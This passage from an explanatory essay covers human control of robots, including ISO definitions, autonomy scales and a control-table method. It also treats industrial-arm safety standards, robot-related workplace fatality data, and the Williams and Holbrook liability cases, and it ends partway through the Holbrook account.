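# Human control over robots: industrial arms, teleoperated machines, shared autonomy, implants and self-driving vehicles, and who answers for harm

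## What it means to control a robot

A robot is a machine that carries out physical tasks under the direction of a program, usually with the help of sensors. People control robots in different ways. An engineer may program every motion of a factory arm weeks before it runs, while a surgeon at a console guides an instrument as it cuts. The difference matters most after an accident, because whether someone should answer for the harm depends largely on what they controlled and how much they could still change once the machine was moving.

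### What counts as a robot

Karel Čapek gave the word "robot" its modern sense in his 1921 play *R.U.R.*, borrowing a term for forced labour, and engineers have argued for decades about what it covers. Joseph Engelberger, a pioneer of industrial robots, admitted that he could recognise a robot but not define one (cited in Haidegger, 2021, *Taxonomy and Standards in Robotics*).

Haidegger describes ISO 8373, a vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), as the most widely used reference. The current edition, ISO (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". "Actuated" means that the machine has actuators, parts that turn electrical, hydraulic or pneumatic energy into motion. The standard defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's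 current state and sensing, without human intervention. A draft of the next edition, ISO (2025), which ISO has sent to its members for enquiry, keeps both definitions.

The definition, read strictly, excludes some machines that most people would call robots. ISO classes the teleoperated manipulator, an arm that a person operates from a distance, as a "robotic device", which uses robot technology but lacks some characteristic of a robot, presumably autonomy. Yet the draft also defines teleoperation as real-time control of a *robot's* motion by a human at a remote site, and its examples include bomb disposal and surgery. The two entries are hard to reconcile. Haidegger defines robots more widely, as machines that may be pre-programmed, teleoperated or making decisions by their own computation. The wider definition is better for questions of control because it keeps machines operated by a person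 in the comparison.

Many engineers instead define a robot as a machine that repeats a cycle of sensing, thinking and acting. Haidegger's collection of some thirty definitions includes one of this kind from Mel Siegel of Carnegie Mellon University and a similar one from Gill Pratt of the Toyota Research Institute, who calls the feedback loop between these steps the key to robotics. In the sensing step, encoders measure the angles of the robot's joints, and cameras or distance sensors may measure its surroundings. The thinking step, also called planning, turns those measurements into the next movement. Planning can be as simple as working out how the joints should turn between two stored positions, or as difficult as finding a way through traffic. The actuators then carry out the movement, the sensors measure the result, and the cycle starts again. Rodney Brooks, another roboticist in the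 collection, adds that the action must change something outside the machine's body, which includes robot vacuum cleaners but excludes washing machines.

The cycle is useful for thinking about control because a person can take over any of its steps, or decide one before the machine is switched on.

### Four ways to control one

In programmed control, someone sets the robot's motions or rules before runtime, the period when the robot is operating. This usually involves at least two people. In its draft vocabulary, ISO distinguishes the task program, which a "task programmer" writes for one specific job, from the control program, which sets the robot's basic capabilities and responses. The control program is usually written before installation, and afterwards only the manufacturer can modify it. A factory that writes its own task programs therefore still depends on a control program it did not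 write and cannot change.

A person can also steer the robot directly while it moves. The operator may stand beside it with a hand-held control unit or work from another room or continent. Control from a distance is called teleoperation. In leader-follower control, a common arrangement, the robot copies the motion of a device that the person moves. The human does most of the planning, while the robot supplies the force and the sensing, often through a camera.

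In shared control, the person's command and the robot's own command combine to produce one movement. ISO's draft calls the corresponding operating mode "semi-autonomous" and allows the person's input to override the program, for instance in steering, or the program to override the person, for instance to avoid a collision. The system's designer has to choose which command takes priority in which situation, so an engineer who is not present may have decided the outcome of a disagreement between user and machine months earlier.

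Lastly, a person can set goals, watch the robot, and step in or stop it if something looks wrong, while the robot works out its movements between instructions. Engineers call this supervisory control. ISO's vocabulary has no entry for the term. The closest entry in the 2021 edition is "operator", the person who starts, monitors and stops the operation. The draft adds changing parameters and programs to the operator's tasks.

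The power to stop a machine is useful only if the person notices the problem and trusts their own judgement over the machine's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts how, in 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the automated Aegis defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. Two warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains assumed that the cruiser had better information and did not dispute it. The parallel is loose, because Aegis was not a robot in the ISO sense and the captains were not its supervisors, but they had a chance to object and deferred to an automated system instead.

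One machine can switch between several of these arrangements in a day. A factory arm is under direct manual control while a programmer teaches it its positions, and under programmed control once production starts.

### Little steering does not mean much autonomy

A robot can work without anyone steering it and still have little autonomy, so full human control and full robot autonomy are not two ends of a single line. A typical welding arm on a car line goes through the same points at the same speeds all shift, with nobody steering it. If a car body arrives ten centimetres out of place, an arm with no sensor for that will weld the wrong spot. Nobody steers a robot vacuum cleaner either, but it will go round a chair that someone puts in its way.

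People steer the two machines equally little, but only the vacuum cleaner selects its movements in response to what it meets. People made every choice about the welding arm's path in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes typical industrial robots as following completely defined scripts with minimal sensory input and no learning or reasoning.

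ISO's note on autonomy similarly bases the degree of autonomy in an application on the quality of the machine's decision-making and its independence from humans. The welding arm is largely independent but makes almost no decisions. It is an example of automation, in which a machine carries out a function a person would otherwise perform. Haidegger reports that ISO recommended dropping the words "automation" and "automatic" from its robotics vocabulary to avoid confusion, but the 2021 edition still defines an industrial robot as "automatically controlled". Engineers have published several scales for grading autonomy, but a grade alone does not identify who controlled the machine.

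### Five classes of robot

The table sorts robots by who acts while the robot is running, who acted beforehand, and what a person can still change. In the third row, "shared autonomy" is a design built on shared control in which the robot infers what the user wants and adjusts how much it helps. The last row follows ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Automated driving systems, at levels 3 to 5, perform the complete driving task.

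| Class | Who or what acts at runtime | Who acted earlier | What a person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed industrial arm | The arm runs its program; an operator starts and watches it | The manufacturer, the task programmer, and whoever designed the workspace and its guards | Stop the arm, or alter the program for later runs |
| Teleoperated robot | A person steers from a distance | The designers of the robot, its controls and its communication link | Nearly every movement, as long as the link works |
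| Shared-autonomy system | User and robot together | The designers who set how the two commands combine | The course of the movement, within the limits of that design |
| Implanted device | The device, from its own measurements, or the wearer, through recorded brain activity | The manufacturer, and the clinician who chose the settings | Often the settings, seldom a single output |
| Self-driving vehicle | The driving system; a person in the car or at a remote centre may stand by | The developer, and the company that runs the service | Depends on the vehicle: take over, advise it, or ask it to stop |

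This is a working scheme that no standards body has issued. ISO sorts robots by mechanical structure (manipulators, mobile platforms, wearable robots) and by intended use (industrial, service, medical), and has no class for implants. Many implants would not meet its definition of a robot, since a device that stimulates a nerve doesn't travel or handle anything. They belong in the comparison because some change what they do to the body without a new human command.

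The five classes can overlap because they do not all describe the same thing. "Implanted" describes where a device sits, while the other labels describe, more or less directly, who steers. A paralysed person might use an implanted brain-computer interface, which turns recorded brain activity into commands, to move a robotic arm whose software corrects the grasp. That system is both an implant and a case of shared autonomy, so an investigator would need to ask the questions in both rows.

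### Causing harm, deserving blame, owing money

"Responsible" has several meanings that are easily confused. A person is causally responsible for an injury if their actions helped cause it. They are morally responsible if blame or praise would be fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame. A person is legally responsible if the law imposes a consequence on them, such as a punishment or a duty to pay compensation, which can happen even when nobody would blame them.

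Under the common law, the judge-made law of countries such as the United States, courts mostly use two standards to decide who owes compensation for harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* and Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States* describe them similarly. Negligence makes a person liable only if they failed to take the care that the law requires, so a driver who injures a pedestrian despite taking proper care owes no compensation. Strict liability makes a person liable for the harm whether or not they were careless. Someone who blasts with dynamite, for example, has a duty not to injure anyone at all, so proof of perfect care is no defence.

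Philosophers usually recognise two conditions for moral responsibility, each necessary and together sufficient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over the action and must have known enough about what they were doing. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* divides the control condition into a causal connection with the outcome and a free choice to act. Most philosophers treat control and knowledge as separate, though the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* mention some who count knowledge as part of control.

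In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems not to be to blame, even though he had control of his hand. But he might be to blame for his ignorance if he works at the gym and threw away the instruction booklet unread, or if he never looked at the warning sign above the button. Most philosophers hold that blameworthy ignorance is not a full excuse.

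Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is blameworthy. Zimmerman, Rosen and others argue that a person's ignorance is blameworthy only if it goes back to a moment when they knew they were doing wrong, which would excuse many careless people. Philosophers also disagree about what a person must foresee to be blamed for an injury. Some require a belief that that kind of injury might follow, while others think it is enough to believe that somebody might get hurt. The difference matters for people who program robots, because they can rarely picture the particular injury but can often see that somebody will eventually reach into the path of the arm.

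With robots, control and knowledge often belong to different people. An early example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a poorly designed interface and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She was at the controls but had little means of telling which messages mattered. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

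Some writers conclude that complex machines leave a responsibility gap, where no one seems to meet the conditions for being responsible for a harm. Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues (2008) argue instead, in *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, that difficulty in dividing up responsibility does not justify giving up on assigning it, and that developers and producers cannot disown all of it. This seems right as a starting point for an inquiry, though it leaves open how much each person should answer for.

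The five classes matter because each divides control and knowledge differently among the people involved. The programmer of a factory arm chose its path but may never have met the worker who steps into it, and that worker knows where people stand but can do little except press stop. A teleoperator has much of both control and knowledge, but sees the scene through a camera. In a shared-autonomy system, the user knows what they meant to do, the designer knows how the software treats such commands, and neither alone produced the movement. The wearer of an implant feels its effects but may not know why its output changed, while the clinician who understands the settings is usually elsewhere. Someone sitting in a self-driving car may see the road clearly but have no part in the driving.

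## How to classify a robot by who controls what

Engineers usually describe how a person and a robot divide the work by giving the robot a level on a scale from full human control to full autonomy. There are many such scales, and they measure different things. Redfield (2021), in *A review of robotics taxonomies in terms of form and structure*, compared published classifications of robots, tasks and behaviours and found them "deeply fragmented". A level therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from. Even then, it leaves out much of what someone judging an accident needs to know, and a plain table of who does what is often more useful.

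### Ladders from human to machine

Researchers still use an early scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how human operators and computers could divide the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale's ten levels mostly concern decisions. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4, but the person can still choose something else. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only when asked at level 8, and decides for itself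 whether to report at level 9. At level 10 it decides and acts without the person.

The 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. This matters more for robots than the wording of the levels, because each function can have its own level. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review, applies the ten-point scale to farm robots in this way, at the decision and action stages. A fruit-picking robot, for instance, might find ripe fruit without help but wait for a farmer's approval before each cut, a difference that a single level for the whole machine could not show.

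*Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) presents a ten-level scale designed specifically for robots. Each level assigns sensing, planning and acting to the human, the robot or both. The table uses Redfield's list of the levels.

| Level | Sensing | Planning | Acting | What marks the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | Human | Human | Human | The robot does nothing |
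| 2. Teleoperation | Both | Human | Both | The human steers |
| 3. Assisted teleoperation | Both | Human | Both | The robot avoids obstacles by reflex |
| 4. Batch processing | Both | Human | Robot | The human sets goal and plan, the robot carries them out |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Robot | Both generate plans, the human selects one |
| 6. Shared control, human initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The human monitors the robot |
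| 7. Shared control, robot initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The robot asks for help |
| 8. Executive control | Robot | Both | Robot | The human gives only the goal |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Robot | Robot | The human monitors and may override at any time |
| 10. Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | No human intervenes |

The columns alone do not determine the level. Levels 5, 6 and 7 have identical entries but differ in who selects the plan or who starts an intervention. The order of levels 8 and 9 is also debatable. In executive control (level 8), the person chooses the goal but does not watch, while in supervisory control (level 9), the person watches throughout but plans nothing unless they override. Which leaves the person with more control depends on whether choosing the goal matters more than watching the robot pursue it. Supervisory control in the wider sense, where one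 person both sets goals and watches, covers both levels.

### Schemes with more than one dimension

Monika Simmler and Ruth Frischknecht wanted a tool that lawyers and managers could use without technical training. In *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (2020), they argue that earlier schemes tended to cover either automation, meaning how much of the task the machine takes over, or technical autonomy, meaning how independently it carries the task out. Their taxonomy divides automation and autonomy into five levels each and combines them in a grid.

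The grid's automation levels follow the same logic as the older ladders. The machine offers options (level 1), acts with human approval (2), acts unless a human vetoes (3), acts and then informs the human (4), or acts without informing anyone (5). The grid has no level for purely manual work because it covers only tasks in which a machine takes some part.

The autonomy levels come from four yes-or-no questions. Can an observer trace how the system turns input into output? Does the same input always lead to the same output? Can the system learn from experience? Can it expand its original input, for example by cooperating with other systems? A simple calculator is at level 1 because an observer can trace how it works, the same input always gives the same output, and it neither learns nor looks for new data. Each further level adds one property: opacity at level 2, variable output at level 3,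 learning at level 4 and the ability to expand its input at level 5. Simmler and Frischknecht use self-driving cars to show why both axes matter. They put all self-driving cars at the top of the automation axis, but a car that always responds to the same information in the same way is much less autonomous than one that learns and exchanges data with other agents.

The grid is useful for questions of responsibility because its two axes roughly match the two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. More automation leaves people with less control over what the machine does, and more technical autonomy makes it harder for them to understand and explain what it did. But the autonomy axis is crude. Its four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible sets of answers, and its five levels describe only five of them. For example, a robot that picks up reports of blocked corridors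 from other robots but never learns from experience would arguably be open without being adaptable, and no level fits it. Simmler and Frischknecht concede that yes-or-no answers are a simplification, since a system can have each property to a degree, but say that a practical tool needs this simplification.

Researchers at the University of Chicago went further in separating the meanings of autonomy. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers and found that 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of these meant the absence of a human operator's involvement at runtime. Kim and colleagues call this operational autonomy and distinguish it from five other forms:

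- Intentional autonomy is the degree to which the robot itself pursues a goal at runtime.
- Shared autonomy is the degree to which human and robot are both intentionally involved at runtime. This is wider than the usual engineering sense, because it also covers cases where the two take turns.
- Non-deterministic autonomy is the degree to which people leave the robot's behaviour unspecified before runtime.
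- Cognitive autonomy is the degree to which the robot takes cognitive action, such as reasoning or making decisions.
- Physical autonomy is the degree to which it takes physical action, which a cage or a short battery life would restrict.

Non-deterministic autonomy is the most useful addition for questions of control because it takes into account the people who acted before the robot started. It is also hard to measure. Kim and colleagues suggest counting the "if" statements in the program or the different environments the robot may encounter, but point out that the program would still determine what the robot does in any given situation.

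The most recent of these schemes is for people who draft laws. *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) sorts robots by physical form and by the autonomy of their control system, meaning the software and firmware that govern their behaviour. Its autonomy levels depend on the difference between motions, actions and tasks. A motion is a single physical movement. An action is a sequence of motions that accomplishes something, such as picking up a box. A task is a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, such as stocking a shelf.

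In a non-autonomous system, a human determines both the actions and the motions, through a script or by remote command. A low-autonomy system works out its own motions from sensor input but follows action sequences that people specified in advance. A high-autonomy system generates the action sequences as well. The Foundation gives the example of a robot that, when told to load the dishwasher, works out which items to pick up and where to put them. The scheme leaves out autonomous vehicles, drones and machines that propel themselves in water, because the Foundation expects legislators to regulate those separately.

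### What a single level leaves out

A scale that counts only human intervention at runtime does not measure how much people determined the robot's behaviour beforehand. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a destination. Its programmer can specify each step (forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre) or only the destination, and let the robot find a path. If nobody intervenes during the trip, the robot's operational autonomy is the same in both cases, even though a person chose every turn in the first.

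A different problem with the Foundation for American Innovation's lowest level is that it groups scripted robots with teleoperated ones, because a human determined the motions of both. The programmer may have written the script months before an accident and had no way to react to it, whereas the teleoperator was steering when it happened. The Foundation's draft definitions list scripted and teleoperated systems as separate sub-types, so a statute could treat them differently, but someone told only that a robot is "non-autonomous" cannot tell which kind it is.

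Ladders also tend to assume that the robot takes on whatever the human gives up, so that, as Kim and colleagues describe it, 90% human involvement implies 10% robot involvement. The welding arm does not fit this assumption because nobody steers it and it decides almost nothing. A drone swarm does not fit either, because it can require a lot from both the operator and the drones at once.

Treating different functions as one can also make research results look contradictory. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy increased people's trust in a robot and another in which it reduced that trust. They suggest both may be right, because one appears to measure human intervention and the other the robot's cognitive abilities.

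Another difficulty is that a level describes a mode of operation, and a robot can change modes, as a factory arm does between teaching and production. The Foundation for American Innovation treats autonomy as a property of the control system, not the hardware, so software updates can also change a machine's level over time. A manufacturer will probably quote the level for normal operation, but the robot may have been in a different mode when it hit someone.

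There is still a good case for levels. A legislature that wants to require insurance for certain robots, for example, has to specify which ones in terms that officials and manufacturers can apply without a long inquiry, and a level lets it do so in one line. The Foundation designed its definitions so that a drafter can combine a hardware term, such as "mobile robot", with an autonomy level. The rule can then cover robots operating under a high-autonomy system, hardware capable of running one, or the software alone. Simmler and Frischknecht similarly argue that people with little or no technical expertise should be able to use a taxonomy, and that the exact number of levels matters less than recognizing that automation and autonomy come in degrees. The SAE levels for driving automation and comparable scales for medical robots each provide similar shorthand within one field.

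This defence of levels is convincing for deciding which machines a rule covers. It is much weaker for establishing who controlled a particular machine on a particular day, because two robots at the same level can leave the decisive choice to different people.

### Filling in a control table

A control table answers that question more directly, with a row for each of six functions: choosing the goal, sensing the surroundings, planning the movement, carrying it out, monitoring it, and stopping. Each row lists who performs the function, when, with what information, in how much time, and who can override the result.

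The control table needs a separate row for the goal because some classifications leave it out. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review, counts a robot as fully autonomous even if a person told it to fetch food or clean, as long as the robot handled every action itself. That is reasonable for comparing what robots can do, but an investigator also needs to know who gave the robot its task. The review is otherwise a good model for a control table, because it lists movement, speech, facial expression, lights and display separately and marks each as controlled by a human, controlled by the robot, or unused.

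Monitoring and stopping also need separate rows, because someone watching a video feed may be unable to stop the robot, and someone standing next to a stop button may not be watching.

The "when" entry should include the time before runtime, so one row will often name more than one party. Sensing, for example, involves the robot during the trip and the engineer who decided where to mount the sensors. If the robot has more than one mode, the table should show what changes between them. If nobody performs a function, the entry should be "nobody", because investigators often look for these gaps.

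Information and time have their own columns because a person can be formally in charge and have almost no practical control. The National Research Council (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The table should show whether a person in such a job could have learned of a problem early enough to act on it.

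The override entry should list who can override the robot, in which modes, and which command takes priority if two conflict. A remote operator who can steer only after the robot requests help has a much weaker override than one who can take over at any time.

### A hospital delivery robot

Suppose a wheeled robot carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to the wards. A nurse enters the destination and the robot finds its own way. If it makes no progress for thirty seconds, it calls a remote helper, who sees through its camera and can drive it past the obstacle. Anyone nearby can press a stop button on its body. According to the interview study *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, a teleoperated robot needs a person's attention for the entire task, while a person can supervise a delivery robot and give it orders at intervals.

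The table below fills in the details with made-up but plausible figures.

| Function | Who performs it, and when | Information | Time | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The nurse, before the trip | The ward's order, but not the state of the corridors | As long as the nurse needs | The nurse can cancel the trip |
| Sensing | The robot, throughout, with sensors the manufacturer chose; the helper too, during a call | A laser scanner at shin height and a forward camera; the helper has only the camera | Many readings a second; the helper's picture arrives half a second late | Nobody |
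| Planning | The installer, who drew the map and the forbidden zones before the robot entered service; the robot, during the trip; the helper, during a call | The building as it was at installation; current sensor readings; the camera picture | Days for the installer, fractions of a second for the robot, minutes for the helper | The helper can replace the robot's route, but only during a call |
| Movement | The robot; the helper, during a call | As for sensing | As for sensing | The robot's automatic collision stop takes priority over the helper |
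| Monitoring | The robot, under a rule the developer wrote; the helper, during a call; otherwise nobody | Progress along the route | Thirty seconds before a call | Ward staff can telephone the helper |
| Stopping | The robot, for obstacles it detects; anyone within reach of the button | The scanner's readings; whatever the bystander happens to see | A second or two for a bystander | The button takes priority over everything until someone resets it |

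The stop button probably gives people less control than it appears to, because it takes time to use, as the time column shows. If the robot travels at one metre per second and a bystander takes two seconds to notice a problem and reach the button, the robot covers two metres before it begins to brake. The button can keep a stationary robot still, or stop one that has already hit something and is still pushing, but it will seldom prevent the first contact.

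Bystanders may also behave differently depending on who they think is controlling the robot. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Torre and colleagues in which people were less likely to swerve to avoid a collision with an autonomous robot than with a teleoperated one. The information column could therefore usefully include whether the robot shows people nearby that a helper has taken over.

The remote helper's control is weak in a different way, because it starts only when the robot calls. If a patient's drip line hangs across the corridor above the scanner's height, the robot may catch it and keep going. The robot is still making progress, so it never calls. The helper has no chance to intervene, and the nurse chose the destination without knowing about the line. The choices that mattered were where the manufacturer put the scanner and when the developer programmed the robot to call.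 In another case, a bed blocks the corridor and the helper runs over a visitor's foot while driving the robot round it. Here the helper was steering, so the questions are what the camera showed, how late the picture arrived, and why the collision stop did not work.

This robot gets quite different ratings on the published scales. On the scale from Beer and colleagues, it is at level 8 of 10 while it travels alone, because a person sets the goal and the robot does the rest. Level 7 fits better if one counts its ability to call for help. It drops to level 3, assisted teleoperation, when the helper drives it with the collision stop active. The Foundation for American Innovation gives wheeled warehouse robots that manoeuvre around obstacles as an example of low autonomy, and the delivery robot belongs in the same category. It finds its own path, but people specify the sequence of loading, travelling,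 waiting and returning.

The same robot is therefore near the top of one scale and "low-autonomy" on another, and neither scale is wrong. Beer and colleagues rate it highly because it gets to the ward without help, whereas the Foundation reserves its highest level for machines that decide what to do as well as how to move. Neither rating accounts for the developer's thirty-second rule, which is why nobody was watching in the drip-line case.

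## Fixed industrial arms: control by programming and safeguarding

A fixed industrial arm is the clearest case of programmed control, so the people with most of the control over it are not present when it hits someone.

### Who settles what before the shift

The arm's maker designs the mechanism and writes the control program, which determines how fast the arm can move and how it brakes. A bare arm cannot do a job, so a system integrator, a firm that builds robots into production cells, adds the gripper or welding tool, the fences and the sensors. The integrator also decides what the machinery does when someone opens a door. The task programmer often works for the same firm. The employer trains the workers, writes the maintenance procedures and decides how strictly to enforce them.

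The main safety standard for these robots, ISO 10218, covers only some of these people. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for system integrators, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). Neither part is written for employers, whose duties come mostly from national workplace law. The standard is voluntary, but contracts often require it, and laws such as the EU Machinery Regulation can give it legal weight.

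The 2025 editions replaced those of 2011. For Part 1, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists new requirements for operating modes and a division of robots into two classes, the first broadly for small arms with little force. The revision also clarifies the rules on functional safety, which concern how reliably the safety-related parts of the control system, such as the circuit that stops the arm, must work. It now covers cybersecurity as far as it affects safety. This bears directly on control because anyone who gets into the controller and raises a speed limit helps determine how the arm moves.

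Part 2, published in February 2025, is now 223 pages long (ISO, 2025). An industry article, Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains that the 2011 edition covered the robot and its tool but only implied the workpiece, the intended use and the safeguarding. The new edition covers all of these explicitly. This is sensible, because an arm that is fairly harmless when carrying foam can be lethal when carrying sheet steel. ISO also moved its requirements for robots that work close to people from a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, into the standard. The Robot Report notes that Part 2 emphasizes risk assessment. In practice, the integrator has to work out in advance who might come near the arm and why.

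### Manual, automatic and collaborative running

A person at the arm has the most control over it in manual mode, when a programmer may stand inside the fence and move the arm with a teach pendant, a hand-held control panel. The standard limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second at reduced speed. If the programmer takes half a second to react, the arm can travel up to another 12.5 centimetres before it starts braking. The pendant has a three-position enabling switch, and the arm can move only while the programmer holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either. The programmer must also keep a motion key pressed, which engineers call hold-to-run control.

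In automatic mode the arm runs its program at full speed and guards keep people out. A typical cell has a fence with an interlocked door, and opening the door stops the arm. Some cells use light curtains, which stop the arm when something breaks a beam. Before maintenance, workers are supposed to cut the power and put a personal lock on the switch or door so that nobody can restart the machine around them. This procedure, called lockout/tagout, depends on each worker doing it every time, whereas the guards work automatically.

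Collaborative operation lets people share the space with a moving arm. One method limits the arm's force and speed so that a collision should not injure anyone. Another lets a person guide the arm by hand. A third, speed-and-separation monitoring, measures how far away people are and slows or stops the arm before they can reach it. ISO now uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots", because an arm that is safe to touch may be holding a dangerous tool, such as a knife.

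### How far away is far enough

Speed-and-separation monitoring depends on a distance that someone calculates in advance. The arm must begin to stop while the person is still far enough away that the two cannot meet before it comes to rest. The minimum distance S is

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + b + allowances

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The reaction time t_r is how long the system takes to detect the person and signal the arm to stop, t_s is how long the arm then takes to do so, and b is how far it travels while braking. The person keeps walking during both periods, so v_h is multiplied by the sum of t_r and t_s.

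Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves at 1.0 metre per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. In the total of 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.10 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 metres while braking. The total is 0.89 metres before allowances.

The allowances cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm, and how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. They can easily take the distance past a metre. If a slower sensor raises the reaction time from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, the distance grows by 0.26 metres. At half the speed and with the same rate of braking, the arm stops in 0.15 seconds and the distance falls to about 0.49 metres. Many systems therefore slow the arm as someone approaches and stop it only if the person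 comes closer.

The formula represents a person only by their speed. The person doesn't have to notice the arm or press anything, which is an advantage over a stop button. But the integrator has assumed how fast they will move, and someone who runs may reach the arm before it has stopped.

### What the accident figures show

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the best national count, 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the descriptions in the official census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "laser guided", then read each match. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths, and in 32 cases the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power.

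At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. The descriptions of 17 of those deaths named the type of work, and in 12 of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs bring people inside the guards, often in a hurry because production has stopped, so safeguards that only keep people out of the cell don't protect them.

Layne believes his keywords missed some deaths. EHS Today reported an earlier NIOSH figure of at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne's count even though it covers a shorter period. The difference shows how much such counts depend on how researchers define a robot and search for cases.

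In a more recent study, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 1,076 claims, of which 87% involved fixed-base robots and one involved a death. About 85% were for medical care alone or no more than a week off work. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but they did not count robots or hours worked, and Ohio lost many manufacturing jobs in those years.

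The reviewers classed three-quarters of the claims as involving "collaborative" robots, but that category probably includes many ordinary arms that someone was loading or tending. It covered applications such as welding and material handling, and the data begin in 2001, well before most factories had arms designed to work beside people. A fifth of all the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while lifting parts, which no safeguard on the robot's motion would have prevented.

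Suresh and colleagues cite 77 robot-related incidents involving serious injuries that employers nationwide reported to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration between 2015 and 2022. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, the source of that figure, recommends guards and collision avoidance that can detect individual hands and limbs. It also recommends focusing on preventing finger amputations after contact, a task to which a system that tracks only whole bodies would be poorly suited.

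### Robert Williams, 1979

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford worker in Michigan, is often described as the first person killed by a robot. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that a robot's arm hit him in the head as he fetched a part. But according to the court record, *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Sullivan, 1987), he had gone into the third level of an automated storage area to investigate a malfunction when a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. On that account the machine wasn't a fixed arm, though the dispute that followed could arise over any guarded robot.

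Williams's estate sued Litton, which had designed and built the system, for negligent design and failure to warn. A jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of an implied warranty and awarded $10 million. The two sides then settled for less, and Litton did not admit negligence.

Litton tried to recover the money from Ford, claiming that Ford had promised to train its workers and to keep them out unless the lockout system was on, and had done neither for Williams. The Michigan courts refused to let the claim proceed. Sullivan reasoned that a manufacturer owes workers a duty not to sell a defective product, while an employer owes them a different duty, to supervise and instruct them in using it. Even if Ford had broken its promise, Litton would still be responsible for its own negligence.

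The state's Supreme Court agreed. Levin (1989), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, pointed to workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays injured employees without proof of fault and in return generally protects employers from lawsuits. Ford could lose that protection by expressly agreeing to cover Litton's losses, but a promise to train people was not such an agreement.

The law therefore kept any court from deciding how much Ford was to blame, so the verdict against Litton hardly shows that the employer had little control. The verdict is good evidence, though, that a maker can be liable for harm long after handing over a machine.

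### Wanda Holbrook, 2015

The death of Wanda Holbrook shows the integrator's role more clearly. She was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan factory that made trailer hitches. Its affiliate Flex-N-Gate bought robots from the Japanese maker FANUC and hired an integrator, Prodomax, to build them into assembly lines. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, the federal judge, Jarbou (2021), described what the parties agreed had probably happened.

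Retractable walls divided the line into zones. To enter one, a worker pressed a button by its door and waited for a green light. The robots in that zone stopped and its walls rose, while the rest of the line kept working. On 7 July a robot from zone 150 reached over a lowered wall into zone 140, failed to pick up a misaligned hitch and stalled across the wall. Holbrook needed to be in zone 140 to free the robot with its pendant. The procedure was to walk round and request entry at that zone's door, but for reasons nobody knows, she climbed over the wall instead.

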